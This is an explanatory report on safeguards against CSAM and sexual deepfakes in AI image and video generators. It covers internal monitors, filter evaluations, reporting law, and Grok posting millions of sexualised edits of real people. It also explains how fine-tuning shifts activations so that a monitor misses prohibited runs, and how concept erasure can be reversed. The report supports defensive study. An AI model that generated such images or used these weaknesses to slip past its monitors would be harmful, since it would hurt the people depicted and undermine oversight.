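When a user appeals a decision by an output filter, a reviewer can examine the finished picture. If an internal monitor stopped the run at step 15, the reviewer has only the prompt, any uploaded photograph, a score and perhaps a blurry preview. The user therefore can't prove that the picture would have been harmless, and the provider can't easily check.

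For nudity and gore, the provider can finish a stopped run later and show the result to a reviewer, provided it saved the settings and the first random latent and its sampler adds no further randomness. It can also let a random sample of flagged runs finish, without showing the results to users, to estimate what share of its alarms are false. Neither is an option for suspected CSAM, because finishing the run could create an illegal image.

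Stopping early makes it less likely that the provider holds an illegal file, but it may not remove the risk. The official US text on GovInfo, like British law, defines a "visual depiction" to include electronically stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", and a latent is such data. Under the U.S. Code, a wholly computer-generated picture counts as child pornography only if it is indistinguishable from a picture of a real minor. A separate part of the definition covers pictures altered to show an identifiable child. A blurred estimate from step 5 would probably not qualify as indistinguishable, but one from step 45 might.

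By law, a provider must report when it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an "apparent violation" of certain child abuse laws. It may also choose to report signs that someone is planning or about to commit an offence. The law does not require providers to monitor users or scan for offences.

A high score alone is weak evidence of an apparent violation, especially if most alarms are false. The prompt or an uploaded photograph may be much stronger evidence. If the user plainly asked for CSAM and the monitor stopped the run, the optional report for planned offences seems to apply. The duty to report might apply too, because several of the listed laws also punish attempts. The statute doesn't mention interrupted generation, so providers have to interpret it.

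A report doesn't have to include a picture. The provider decides what to put in it, and the law suggests the user's identity, times, location, images and "other content relating to the incident". A report on a stopped run could therefore contain the prompt, any upload and a clear statement that the generator produced no finished image. Without that statement, police might assume an image exists.

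A provider may have no duty to report some clearly artificial pictures, such as drawings, that could still be criminal. An older version of the U.S. Code's *Reporting of child pornography by electronic communication service providers* included section 1466A, the offence covering obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, among the laws that triggered a report, but the current list leaves it out.

Penalties for not reporting encourage providers to report when in doubt. The U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) raised the maximum fine for a first knowing and wilful failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for the largest providers and $600,000 for others. It also extended how long providers must preserve a report's contents from 90 days to one year. A provider that deletes stopped runs immediately has little to preserve, which leaves a wrongly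 accused user with little evidence for their defence.

### Responses short of a block

A provider can use the same score to choose between several responses. A simple rule is to act if

p > C / (C + H)

The symbols mean the following:

- p is the probability that the run is prohibited.
- H is the harm that the action prevents if the run is prohibited.
- C is the harm that the action causes if the run is permitted.

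If letting a prohibited picture through were 99 times as bad as stopping a permitted one, the provider should stop any run with more than a 1% probability of producing a prohibited picture. A detector with low precision can therefore still be useful. Reporting someone to the police over a false alarm does far more damage than stopping a run, so it requires much stronger evidence. Applying the rule also requires a probability that takes the base rate into account, which CSTI's ranking against harmless prompts doesn't provide.

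The mildest response is to let a flagged run finish and send the picture to an output filter, because a user whose request was harmless may notice nothing. In the made-up example, finishing 50,900 runs instead of stopping them at step 15 of 50 would use about 3.6% of the service's denoising computation, and about 98% of that would go to permitted requests. This response suits adult nudity and gore, but for CSAM it has the drawback of completing the picture.

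Rewriting prompts can also reduce false refusals. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rephrase harmless prompts before sending them to three systems. In the sexual-content category, refusals fell from 68.0% to 50.5% with Imagen 3 and from 36.5% to 7.0% with DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. But the new prompts kept the original meaning only 66% of the time, and only 44% of the time in the illegal-activities category, so many users would get a picture they hadn't asked for. Adding context, such as a note that the picture was for teaching, usually preserved the meaning, while replacing sensitive words often changed it.

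Steering also returns a picture. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared Safe Latent Diffusion at four strengths with blocking by the Stable Diffusion checker and with their own method, DDiffusion, published in May 2026. They used NudeNet to count exposed body parts in pictures generated from four collections of sexual prompts. The last column shows how well pictures generated from harmless captions match their text, and higher is better.

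| Method | Nudity removed | Match between harmless pictures and captions |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 24.56 |
| Steering, weak | 5.2–14.1% | 24.57 |
| Steering, medium | 25.9–44.7% | 24.17 |
| Steering, strong | 50.5–71.1% | 23.57 |
| Steering, maximum | 73.6–82.6% | 23.03 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 71.2–74.7% | not given |
| DDiffusion | 96.7–99.7% | 24.45 |

Strong steering made harmless pictures slightly worse because it was applied to every run. If a monitor triggered the steering only when it detected prohibited content, a user who set off a false alarm would get an altered picture instead of a refusal, and other users would notice no change.

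DDiffusion changes only part of the picture. It first compares the prompt's encoding with sets of harmful and harmless examples, so its alarm comes from the prompt and not from the generator's activations. If the prompt looks harmful, the program generates a complete picture without showing it to the user. It then divides the picture's latent into a grid, disturbs one square at a time with noise, and measures

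Δᵢⱼ = max(0, S(x, r) − S(xᵢⱼ, r))

Here x is the original picture, xᵢⱼ is the picture with square (i, j) disturbed, r represents the harmful concept, and S measures how similar a picture is to r. If disturbing a square makes the picture much less similar to the concept, that square probably contains the harmful content. The program blurs those squares and returns the rest unchanged. Users get no clear refusal, so people testing the filter's limits also learn less.

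The nudity figures are impressive, but the Stable Diffusion checker still flagged 14% to 20% of the outputs as harmful at the default setting, and 14% to 24% across all settings. The checker is unreliable, so some of those flags may be mistakes.

Other results in the paper are hard to reconcile. In one test, blocking every flagged prompt removed only 74.5% of the nudity, while local blurring removed 92.8%. Yet the method flagged 98% to 99% of prompts of this type, so blocking them should have removed nearly all of it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also describe some results as newly composed scenes with clothed figures, which blurring could not produce.

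The DDiffusion paper doesn't report how many harmless prompts the method flags. The high caption score for harmless pictures suggests that the damage is small on average, but the captions describe everyday scenes. An artist may prefer a picture with a blurred corner to no picture, but a picture with the wound blurred is useless to a medical illustrator. Each flagged prompt also requires one extra decoding for every square in the grid, so an 8 by 8 grid would need 64. DDiffusion is unsuitable for suspected CSAM because it always completes the picture before blurring it.

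## What have moderation systems in use achieved?

Companies that run image and video generators have begun to publish figures on their own prompt filters, upload checks and output filters. Some of the most detailed figures are for a CSAM image classifier that OpenAI released on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, also covers interventions to interrupt harmful behaviour and guidance for developers.

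### A classifier trained on real cases

Few developers can lawfully train a detector on CSAM. OpenAI's partnership with NCMEC allowed it to train and test its classifier on access-controlled data from past cases, according to Rodriguez and colleagues.

The classifier gives a main signal for CSAM and a separate signal for whether the material may be AI-generated. OpenAI describes it as the first broadly available classifier with the second signal, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). That signal could help investigators decide which cases may involve a child in immediate danger, but it can't show this conclusively because people also make synthetic abuse images of real children.

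Approved organisations can use the CSAM classifier for free if they have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. It works on existing images and has no access to a generator's internals. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a generation request can include moderation scores, but the CSAM classifier needs a separate request for an image. A developer can therefore use it to check uploads or finished images from any generator.

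Buyers previously had few classifiers to choose from and little information about them. An earlier article in Tech Policy Press counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM. Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API were the vast majority of the outside classifiers that platforms disclosed using. OpenAI (2026) released its classifier with a model card, a document that describes how a model was built, how well it performs and where it is weak. ROOST calls this the first model card for a CSAM classifier.

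### What does a 48% drop in flags mean?

OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline and online. An offline evaluation uses images with known labels, so it can measure recall. An online evaluation uses real traffic, where abusive images are rare and nobody can review everything. Reviewers can measure precision by checking the images a classifier flags, but they don't know which images it misses.

On images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also reported that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second result follows from the first:

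new precision / old precision = 1 / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 1.9

This ratio doesn't determine either tool's precision. It would fit an improvement from 5% to 9.6% or from 50% to 96%. But the new tool's precision can't exceed 100%, so the old tool's can't have been much above 52%. At least about 48% of the old tool's flags must therefore have been false alarms.

With the new classifier, a team that used to review 10,000 flags would review 5,200 and find about as many abusive images. But the comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both classifiers miss. And because the test used uploads, it doesn't directly measure how well the new classifier would screen a generator's output.

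### Three partners, three measures

Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and each reported a different kind of result. At fal, which hosts generative models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This precision figure doesn't measure how many abusive images received lower scores.

The other 28% could include known CSAM or other prohibited pictures. Even so, a company that reported every high-confidence flag without looking at it could send many mistaken reports to NCMEC. The 72% figure would also be lower on a service that receives far less CSAM.

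At invideo AI, which runs a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This rate doesn't measure how often the classifier was right, because a ban also depends on the company's rules and on what else its staff know about the account. The company may also have reviewed lower-scoring flags than fal did.

SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This recall suggests that the classifier can recognise abuse in pictures that don't look like photographs. To judge the result, a provider would also need the false-positive rate on ordinary cartoons, because a detector that flagged every cartoon child would have 100% recall on this test.

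### Lower recall for Black children

The main CSAM signal caught 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. It therefore missed images of Black children 2.5 to 4 times as often as images of children in the other groups.

Rodriguez and colleagues warn that, if the test images are representative, abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected. They credit OpenAI with making the gap visible and expect it to investigate the causes and show improvement. Rodriguez and colleagues think similar biases are likely elsewhere, but nobody can tell whether rival classifiers are better because their developers haven't published model cards. They also point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and that classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image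 Database, probably perform differently.

A lower threshold would catch more images of Black children but also cause more false alarms for everyone. Setting a lower threshold only for Black children would require another classifier to identify race, which would make its own errors. Better training data may help, depending on what causes the gap.

The classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children, according to ROOST, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. A provider could run it on individual frames of a clip, but blur, compression and unusual camera angles might change its accuracy.

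Even the recall figures could be too high. The test images came from past cases, so someone had already found them. If automatic tools found many of them, the collection would contain too few of the images such tools tend to miss.

These assessments aren't entirely independent. ROOST worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to Coop, its free review software, and Camille François, one of Rodriguez's four co-authors, works at ROOST. But the criticism of the racial gap rests on published figures, so readers can check it. OpenAI has called for shared, independent tests of CSAM detectors, and ROOST has started a study of the detectors' accuracy, led by the researcher Rebecca Portnoff.

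### How OpenAI checks an image request

OpenAI describes the several safeguards on ChatGPT's image generator in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new products. The following account of the September 2026 version comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026).

A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policy and can refuse it. If the request goes ahead, a second model examines the text and any uploaded pictures together, because a harmless photograph and an innocent-looking instruction can produce a malicious edit. OpenAI trained this model to reason about the intent of a prompt as well as the content of a picture. The same model checks the generated picture before the user can see it.

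OpenAI can also act against the account. Under the rules it introduced in November, a user who tries to find child abuse material in ChatGPT gets a warning that explains the consequences and offers sources of help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. Someone flagged by mistake would lose a conversation and a day's access, which is much less serious than a mistaken police report.

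### Two filters with different blind spots

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test of the product's April 2026 version. OpenAI generated pictures from prompts designed to break its rules. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus as the label. It then measured how many of the prohibited pictures each filter would have caught.

The test covered the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request before making a picture and tries to turn a harmful request into a safe one.

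| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged prohibited | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prohibited pictures caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Prohibited pictures caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Prohibited pictures caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| All pictures that were harmless or caught | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The figures in the last row are the highest, and they are nearly the same for both modes. They include every harmless picture as a success, even if the filters played no part. The 96.1% and 87.5% are better measures of the filters themselves. Thinking mode produced far fewer prohibited pictures, but the filters missed a larger share of them, perhaps because the remaining pictures were harder to judge.

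The table also helps answer whether two detectors make different mistakes. In standard mode, the image filter missed 12.7% of the prohibited pictures and the prompt filter missed 22.8%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed

0.127 × 0.228 × 685 ≈ 20 pictures.

They actually missed 27. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, and the actual number was 58. The two filters' errors were therefore close to independent, and combining them helped almost as much as it could without negatively correlated errors. A third detector, such as an internal monitor, would improve recall here only if it caught some of the pictures that both filters missed.

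The image filter's 87.3% is much higher than the 30.4% recall on sexual images that Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured for OpenAI's public moderation service, but the two tests used different content and labels, and the filter inside ChatGPT is a separate model that reasons about policy. None of the main studies of internal monitors compared its detector with a deployed filter of this kind.

One weakness is that OpenAI supplied the prompts, the filters and the grader. Taking ten judgements from the same model reduces random errors but doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time. If the grader and the image filter both fail to detect the same kind of harm, those pictures count as harmless instead of as misses.

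### How many prohibited pictures reach the user?

For Images 2.5, OpenAI reported what happened to each test prompt from start to finish. The figures below are for one of the product's two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Prohibited picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
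| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The system blocked nearly nine in ten of the sexual prompts, so safety for those prompts depended almost entirely on the filters. Most of the violent prompts, by contrast, produced an acceptable picture.

The 0.52% figure for sexual prompts is imprecise. The published percentages are consistent with one prohibited picture being shown across 193 prompts. With a sample that small, the true rate on similar prompts could be nearly 3%.

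OpenAI counts a case as "blocked" when its moderation blocked the prompt and the user saw no picture. Some of those prompts might have produced harmless pictures, so dividing the blocked cases by all the unsafe ones would not give a reliable recall figure.

The 2.5 models let through fewer prohibited pictures overall (1.09% and 1.41%) than Images 2.0 (1.64%), but none of the differences was statistically significant. In the April test, only about 0.9% of the pictures from Images 2.0 in standard mode were prohibited and uncaught. The two rates for Images 2.0 probably differ because the test prompts or the grading differed, so comparing rates from different system cards doesn't show whether a product has become safer.

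Neither card gives the share of harmless requests that the filters block, which matters because a system that refused everything would show no prohibited pictures. Neither gives a separate result for CSAM, although OpenAI mentions running several evaluations for risks to minors. The 2.5 card puts compromising pictures of real people in an "other" category with religious satire and several unrelated problems, so it gives no failure rate for non-consensual deepfakes.

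### Video filters and a record of consent

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) has more useful information on false alarms. Sora 2 generates video with sound, and its filters check the prompt, the video frames, written descriptions of the scene and a transcript of the audio. CSAM classifiers and a model that reasons about policy can block the finished clip.

To test the filters, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from people trying to produce prohibited videos. It ran the prompts through a version of the generator designed to comply with every request, graded the results and measured how the filters handled them. The false-positive rates here are 100% minus the published share of harmless clips that passed.

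| Category | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |

CSTI, the internal monitor that compares runs with and without the prompt, had an average recall of 94.5% at a 5% false-positive rate. OpenAI had reported error rates in the same range for an output filter in 2025, before CSTI's results appeared. The two tests used different content, generators and labels, so their results can't be used to rank the methods.

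The harmless clips in the Sora test probably came from the same hostile prompts as the prohibited ones. If so, the false-positive rates would be lower on ordinary requests than in the test. OpenAI chose both the prompts and the grading method, as it did in the tests of its image products.

OpenAI handled consent through Sora 2's product rules, so the 98.4% recall for sexual content with a real person's likeness doesn't show that the filters can recognise a lack of consent. At launch, Sora 2 blocked videos of real people unless those people had opted in through its cameo feature, which let them control the use of their likeness. OpenAI also restricted uploads showing photorealistic people and refused text requests for videos of public figures. Further classifiers checked videos of real people for nudity, so opting in didn't permit sexual content.

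OpenAI scans for CSAM in its own apps and in its services for businesses and developers, but customers who meet strict criteria can have the scanning removed. Test results for the full set of filters wouldn't apply to those customers.

### Safeguards at smaller companies

*Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) describes the safeguards at Runway, which makes video generators. Runway compares everything users upload with databases of known CSAM and uses a classifier to detect new material. Other classifiers look for attempts to create sexual content involving children. Staff review every flag and report confirmed CSAM to NCMEC, and Runway permanently bans users for any violation. The law limits direct measurement of CSAM safeguards, and Runway tests its models before release only "to the extent legally permissible".

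Many companies rely on other companies' detectors. OpenAI has used Thorn's classifier on uploads, along with hashes from Thorn and from its own child safety team. fal uses OpenAI's general moderation service and has begun joining StopNCII.org. StopNCII.org lets people create hashes of their intimate images so that participating platforms can find copies, but those hashes won't match a newly generated deepfake.

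Shared tools give small companies protection they couldn't build themselves. But a picture that one popular classifier misses may get past every company that uses it. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to several hash lists and classifiers, including an NCMEC list of known AI-generated CSAM. Using more than one helps if they make different mistakes.

### Millions of sexualised images from Grok

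Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, with an account on Musk's social network X. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok, according to Newswav. Users flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly.

Two organisations estimated the scale. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 as sexualised, a figure that appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X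 with millions of sexualized images*. The total follows from simple scaling:

12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

The random sampling adds an uncertainty of only about 30,000 images either way, but the definition matters more. CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual positions, so many of the images may have contained no nudity. Its count also included men and children and covered two more days than the newspaper's. For women alone, CCDH estimated almost two million images, close to the newspaper's figure.

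CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age would add to the uncertainty. Some of these sexualised images of children may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

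X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026, which reduced the number of people who could use it but did not prohibit any kind of picture. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions on edits that undress people. The separate Grok app reportedly still allowed such edits of real people after that, so the restrictions apparently didn't cover every way of reaching the generator.

Nobody outside the company knows how many requests Grok's filters refused, so the filters' recall can't be calculated from the counts. When prohibited requests are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false, but that excuse doesn't apply here because at least 41% of the images were sexualised. If X had prohibited them all, a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have had a precision of about 93%.

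X offered a tool for altering photographs of real people, and restricted its use for undressing them only after users had made millions of images. A more accurate detector wouldn't have helped if X's rules allowed these edits. A rule against sexualising any uploaded photograph of a real person could have stopped many of the images without anyone having to judge whether the person had consented. A nudity detector alone would have missed the images that showed people in bikinis.

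The episode brought protests from victims and regulators around the world. The EU's ban on systems that make intimate images of people without their consent took effect 11 months later.

### Why report counts are a poor measure

Runway sent 516 reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline in 2025. Runway scans uploads and reports all the CSAM it confirms, so the number could include CSAM that users uploaded as well as any they generated. An uploaded abuse photograph shows that a user possessed illegal material, but not that the generator's safeguards failed.

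A high number of reports can be a sign of good detection, because a company that doesn't look for CSAM will have almost nothing to report. ROOST notes that a small group of companies sends the overwhelming majority of reports to child safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. If free classifiers lead more companies to check, reports will rise even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

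Ban counts are also hard to compare between companies, because they depend on how many users a company has, how closely it checks them and how strict its rules are. To make safeguards comparable, companies would need to report uploads, refused requests, stopped generations and finished pictures separately. They would also need to review a random sample of requests that passed every filter, since that is the only direct way to estimate what the filters miss on real traffic. The sample would have to be very large when prohibited requests are rare.

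### Do any providers monitor the generator's internals?

OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0, Images 2.5 and Sora 2 describe no detector that reads activations, predicted noise or unfinished latents, and neither does Runway's account of its child safety measures. The Images 2.5 card describes a biological safety check on uploaded pictures and finished output, although its statement that "generation stops if any image is detected to violate" the policy could be read as describing internal monitoring.

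OpenAI's system cards go through the safety layers one by one, so their omission of any detector that reads a generator's internals is moderately strong evidence that the company doesn't use one. It isn't proof, because a company might keep a detector secret to make it harder to evade, or use one only for research. The cards for image generators also don't describe the generators' architecture, so outsiders can't tell whether methods designed for diffusion models would work on them.

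*InGuard* is the research system most likely to be in use, since it comes from Alibaba, which develops image generators and could build a monitor into its own products. The paper presents the system as a way to make public services safer, but it reports only tests on five open-weight models and no production use. It also describes widely deployed classifiers as inspecting a picture only after denoising has finished, which matches OpenAI's system cards.

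The *InGuard* benchmark was designed to be more realistic than older collections of attack prompts. A vision-language model looked at pictures from the internet and wrote prompts, in English and Chinese, that would reproduce them. Some of the harmless prompts come close to a prohibited category. The benchmark's 10,000 prompts cover more varied scenes than the older collections, but they don't show what a service's users ask for, how often they ask for something prohibited, or what they try after a refusal.

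## What survives fine-tuning and the release of model weights?

The five generators in the *InGuard* tests are open-weight models, so anyone can download, run and alter them. A company can attach a monitor to the copy it runs on its own servers, but people who run the model at home don't have to use one. Anyone can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new pictures), and a monitor built for the original may then give wrong results.

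### Who controls the monitor

| Setting | Who controls the internal monitor and output filter | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A provider runs its own model | The provider | Missed content and false alarms |
| A provider runs models that customers have fine-tuned | The provider | The internal monitor may no longer fit the model |
| A user runs downloaded weights | The user | The user can leave out both |

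When users run downloaded weights, an internal monitor has no advantage over an output filter because users can turn off either one, as they could with Stable Diffusion's 2022 safety checker. A developer could build a monitor into the software it publishes with the weights, but users can change that software.

Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, describe what developers can still observe after release. Hosting sites record download counts, and uploaders often name the base model they used and post example pictures. These clues are unreliable because uploaders can give false information, and the clues disappear when models move to file-sharing sites and private forums. Some developers ask for contact details and agreement to a use policy before a download, which records who obtained the model but doesn't control what they do with it.

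People can also use downloaded weights to run online services for the public. The operator of a nudification website could monitor every request, but the site exists to produce the pictures a monitor would stop. Mai and colleagues cite a report that such websites receive more than 40 million unique visitors a month. A better detector won't change what these operators do, so the remedy has to come from the law or from the companies that host the sites and process their payments.

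### Why a monitor can misread a fine-tuned model

Customers fine-tune generators to learn a product, a character or a drawing style. Most use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on file called an adapter:

W′ = W + B · A

Here W is a grid of weights in one layer, and B and A are two much thinner grids. If W has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, it holds about 1.6 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, a common size, holds 40,960 numbers for that layer, or 2.5% as many.

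The adapter changes the activations that later layers compute. Suppose a linear probe gives the original model's activations h a score of s = w · h + b. If fine-tuning changes the activations by d, the new score is

s′ = s + w · d

If w · d is usually positive, the monitor raises more false alarms. If it is usually negative, the monitor misses more prohibited runs, and the provider may notice only a drop in alarms, which looks like an improvement. The monitor still works if d is small or perpendicular to the probe's direction w.

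Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, measured these changes for a different purpose. They collected about a thousand SDXL adapters from CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, some harmless and others specialised in adult sexual content. A classifier that used only the activations, with no prompt, distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.924. Fine-tuning on sexual pictures therefore changes the activations consistently, even when nobody asks for such a picture. The experiment didn't measure how many prohibited runs a monitor built for the original model would miss on the fine-tuned models.

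FlowGuard's recall dropped on unfamiliar generators, which gives a rough idea of how badly a detector can perform after a generator is fine-tuned. Those generators were entirely different models, though, and most fine-tunes change a generator less.

The effect should also depend on what the monitor reads. If an adapter changes CSTI's prompted and unprompted runs in the same way, subtracting one from the other cancels the change. This should help with an adapter that only adds a watercolour style. But if an adapter makes every picture sexual, whatever the prompt, the subtraction could also cancel the evidence that CSTI needs.

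Detectors that read the predicted clean latent may work better after fine-tuning, because adapters usually leave the decoder unchanged, so a given latent still represents the same picture. Detectors that read the text encoding have less protection. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed adapters on a large hosting site and found 13,224 with detailed training records. For about half of those, training had also changed the text encoder.

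A provider can reset the monitor's threshold for each fine-tuned model by running harmless prompts through it. At the speeds reported for CSTI, running 200 such prompts up to step 15 would take about six minutes with SDXL and about 80 minutes with Z-Image. The new threshold would correct the false-positive rate but not restore lost recall. To measure recall, the provider would have to run prohibited requests on the fine-tuned model, which the law generally forbids for CSAM.

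### Checks that do not depend on the weights

Hash matching of uploads, prompt filters, output filters, and account and consent records work the same way whichever model is running, but fine-tuning can make some of them less useful. A customer can train a model to draw a particular character when given an invented word, and a prompt filter won't link that word to the character. An output filter still checks the picture, but it may be less accurate if the fine-tuned model produces an unusual style, just as many filters were less accurate on paintings.

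A provider that carries out the fine-tuning can also check the training pictures with hash matching and classifiers before training starts. It cannot do this when a customer uploads a finished adapter, because the upload does not include the training pictures.

### How many abusive models circulate?

People can train an adapter on a few images with an ordinary home computer and share it separately from the base model. Mai and colleagues cite a count of 35,000 model variants on public hosting sites that could generate non-consensual images of individuals. The count doesn't measure how many people used the variants to make sexual pictures. Hosts may since have removed some of the files, but copies can survive elsewhere.

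CivitAI reported hundreds of thousands of new adapters in a single month, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues. Africa and colleagues examined 63,288 adapters, most for the FLUX family of models. Only 21% came with detailed training information, and 45% gave little more than the base model, the length of training and one special word. A host that relies on these descriptions therefore knows very little about many of the files it distributes.

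Hotline figures are also rising fast, but they count reports rather than models. NCMEC received 4,700 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. The total for 2025 was more than 1.5 million, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. The 22-fold rise from 2024 to 2025 may partly reflect changes in what companies look for and report. The totals also don't separate pictures made with downloaded models from those made on commercial services.

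Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) nevertheless write in *Position* that most AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and most models optimised to produce it, derive from open-source models. The paper gives no percentage, but Portnoff works at Thorn, a child safety organisation with direct experience of the problem.

Hugging Face, another large model-sharing site, generally prohibits models that can produce CSAM, but Kale and colleagues report that enforcement of such rules varies. CivitAI uses concept erasure to keep its own online generator from producing CSAM. This doesn't affect models people download from the site, and CivitAI still relies on users and outside organisations to report harmful ones.

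Some hosts also block files that match a list of known abusive models. These lists use cryptographic hashes, so a file that someone has changed even slightly no longer matches.

### Protections inside the weights

A developer who wants protection to survive release has to put it in the model itself. The developer can filter the training data, erase a concept after training, or try to make the model resist harmful fine-tuning.

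Filtering removes prohibited pictures before the model can learn from them. Removing CSAM alone isn't enough, because a generator can combine things it learned separately. Kale and colleagues demonstrated this with harmless stand-ins, training diffusion models on pictures of blond people and separate pictures of people wearing glasses. The models could then generate blond people in glasses, although no training picture showed the two together.

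Partial filtering has the same problem. The paper describes a 2025 experiment by Cretu and colleagues in which glasses stood in for nudity. After the researchers removed 94% of the pictures of children from the training data, the model could still generate children in glasses. To prevent the combination, a developer would probably have to remove nearly all adult sexual content or nearly all pictures of children, and either would also limit lawful uses.

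Users can fine-tune released weights to add content that was filtered out of the training data. Filtering probably makes this harder than other protections do, because the user has to teach the model something it never learned. But adapters need few training images, so the added difficulty may be small.

Developers apply concept erasure after training. It needs only a written description of the concept, which is a major advantage when images of it are illegal. But Kale and colleagues report that unusual prompts can bring erased content back and that fine-tuning easily reverses safety changes of this kind. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, even fine-tuning on unrelated data can undo safety training. Erasure is therefore more useful to a provider that keeps control of the weights.

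Tamper-resistant training is meant to make harmful fine-tuning fail. One version aims for a model that gets worse at everything when someone trains it on prohibited content. Researchers have tried this with diffusion models, but Kale and colleagues identify three gaps as of July 2026:

- Few methods address adapters, which are what offenders often use.
- Preventing a model from learning two lawful subjects together, such as children and adult nudity, is largely unexplored.
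- Many methods have to train on the content they are meant to block, which developers can't lawfully do with CSAM.

The paper doesn't measure how much further training each protection withstands. Its account suggests that filtering is the most durable starting point and erasure the least durable, and that tamper resistance is still too immature to rely on.

Watermarks are meant to help investigators trace a picture to the model that made it, but they don't prevent anyone from making the picture. Mai and colleagues describe the evidence on whether fine-tuning removes watermarks as mixed.

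### Testing an adapter without making a picture

A host wants to know whether an adapter specialises in CSAM before anyone downloads it, but testing the model by asking it for CSAM would be illegal in the United States and many other countries. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Boston University and Thorn announced an alternative called Gaussian probing, which applies internal monitoring to a whole model instead of a single run.

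The auditor loads the adapter into its base model and gives the model random noise, with no prompt. The model begins denoising while a program records activations from chosen layers. The auditor repeats this with more random noise and averages the results:

Φ = (1/m) · Σⱼ (1/T) · Σₜ Hₜ(νⱼ)

The symbols mean the following:

- νⱼ is the j-th sample of random noise, and m is the number of samples.
- Hₜ(νⱼ) contains the activations at step t, and T is the number of steps.
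- Φ is the list of averages that describes the adapted model.

A simple classifier then compares Φ with the lists for adapters of known types. The auditor never decodes a latent into a picture. Averaging over many noise samples reduces the influence of any one starting point, so the average mostly reflects how the adapter has changed the model.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested the method on harmless and adult adapters from CivitAI and on adapters specialised in CSAM. Authorised organisations kept the CSAM adapters, and the researchers never possessed them. The last column below, calculated from the sample sizes, shows the highest miss rate consistent with a perfect result at 95% confidence.

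| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | Caught | Possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | up to 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | up to 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | up to 4% |

This result is 100% recall, not the 100% accuracy claimed in the press release, because the method also wrongly classified some harmless adapters as CSAM. The error rate was below 1% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and 4.21% for FLUX.1-dev. The method used only 4 noise samples for FLUX.1-dev, versus 512 for the other two models, which may explain some of the difference. It also flagged about 2% to 4% of the adult adapters. Some of those flags could be correct, because people may have trained those adapters partly on CSAM.

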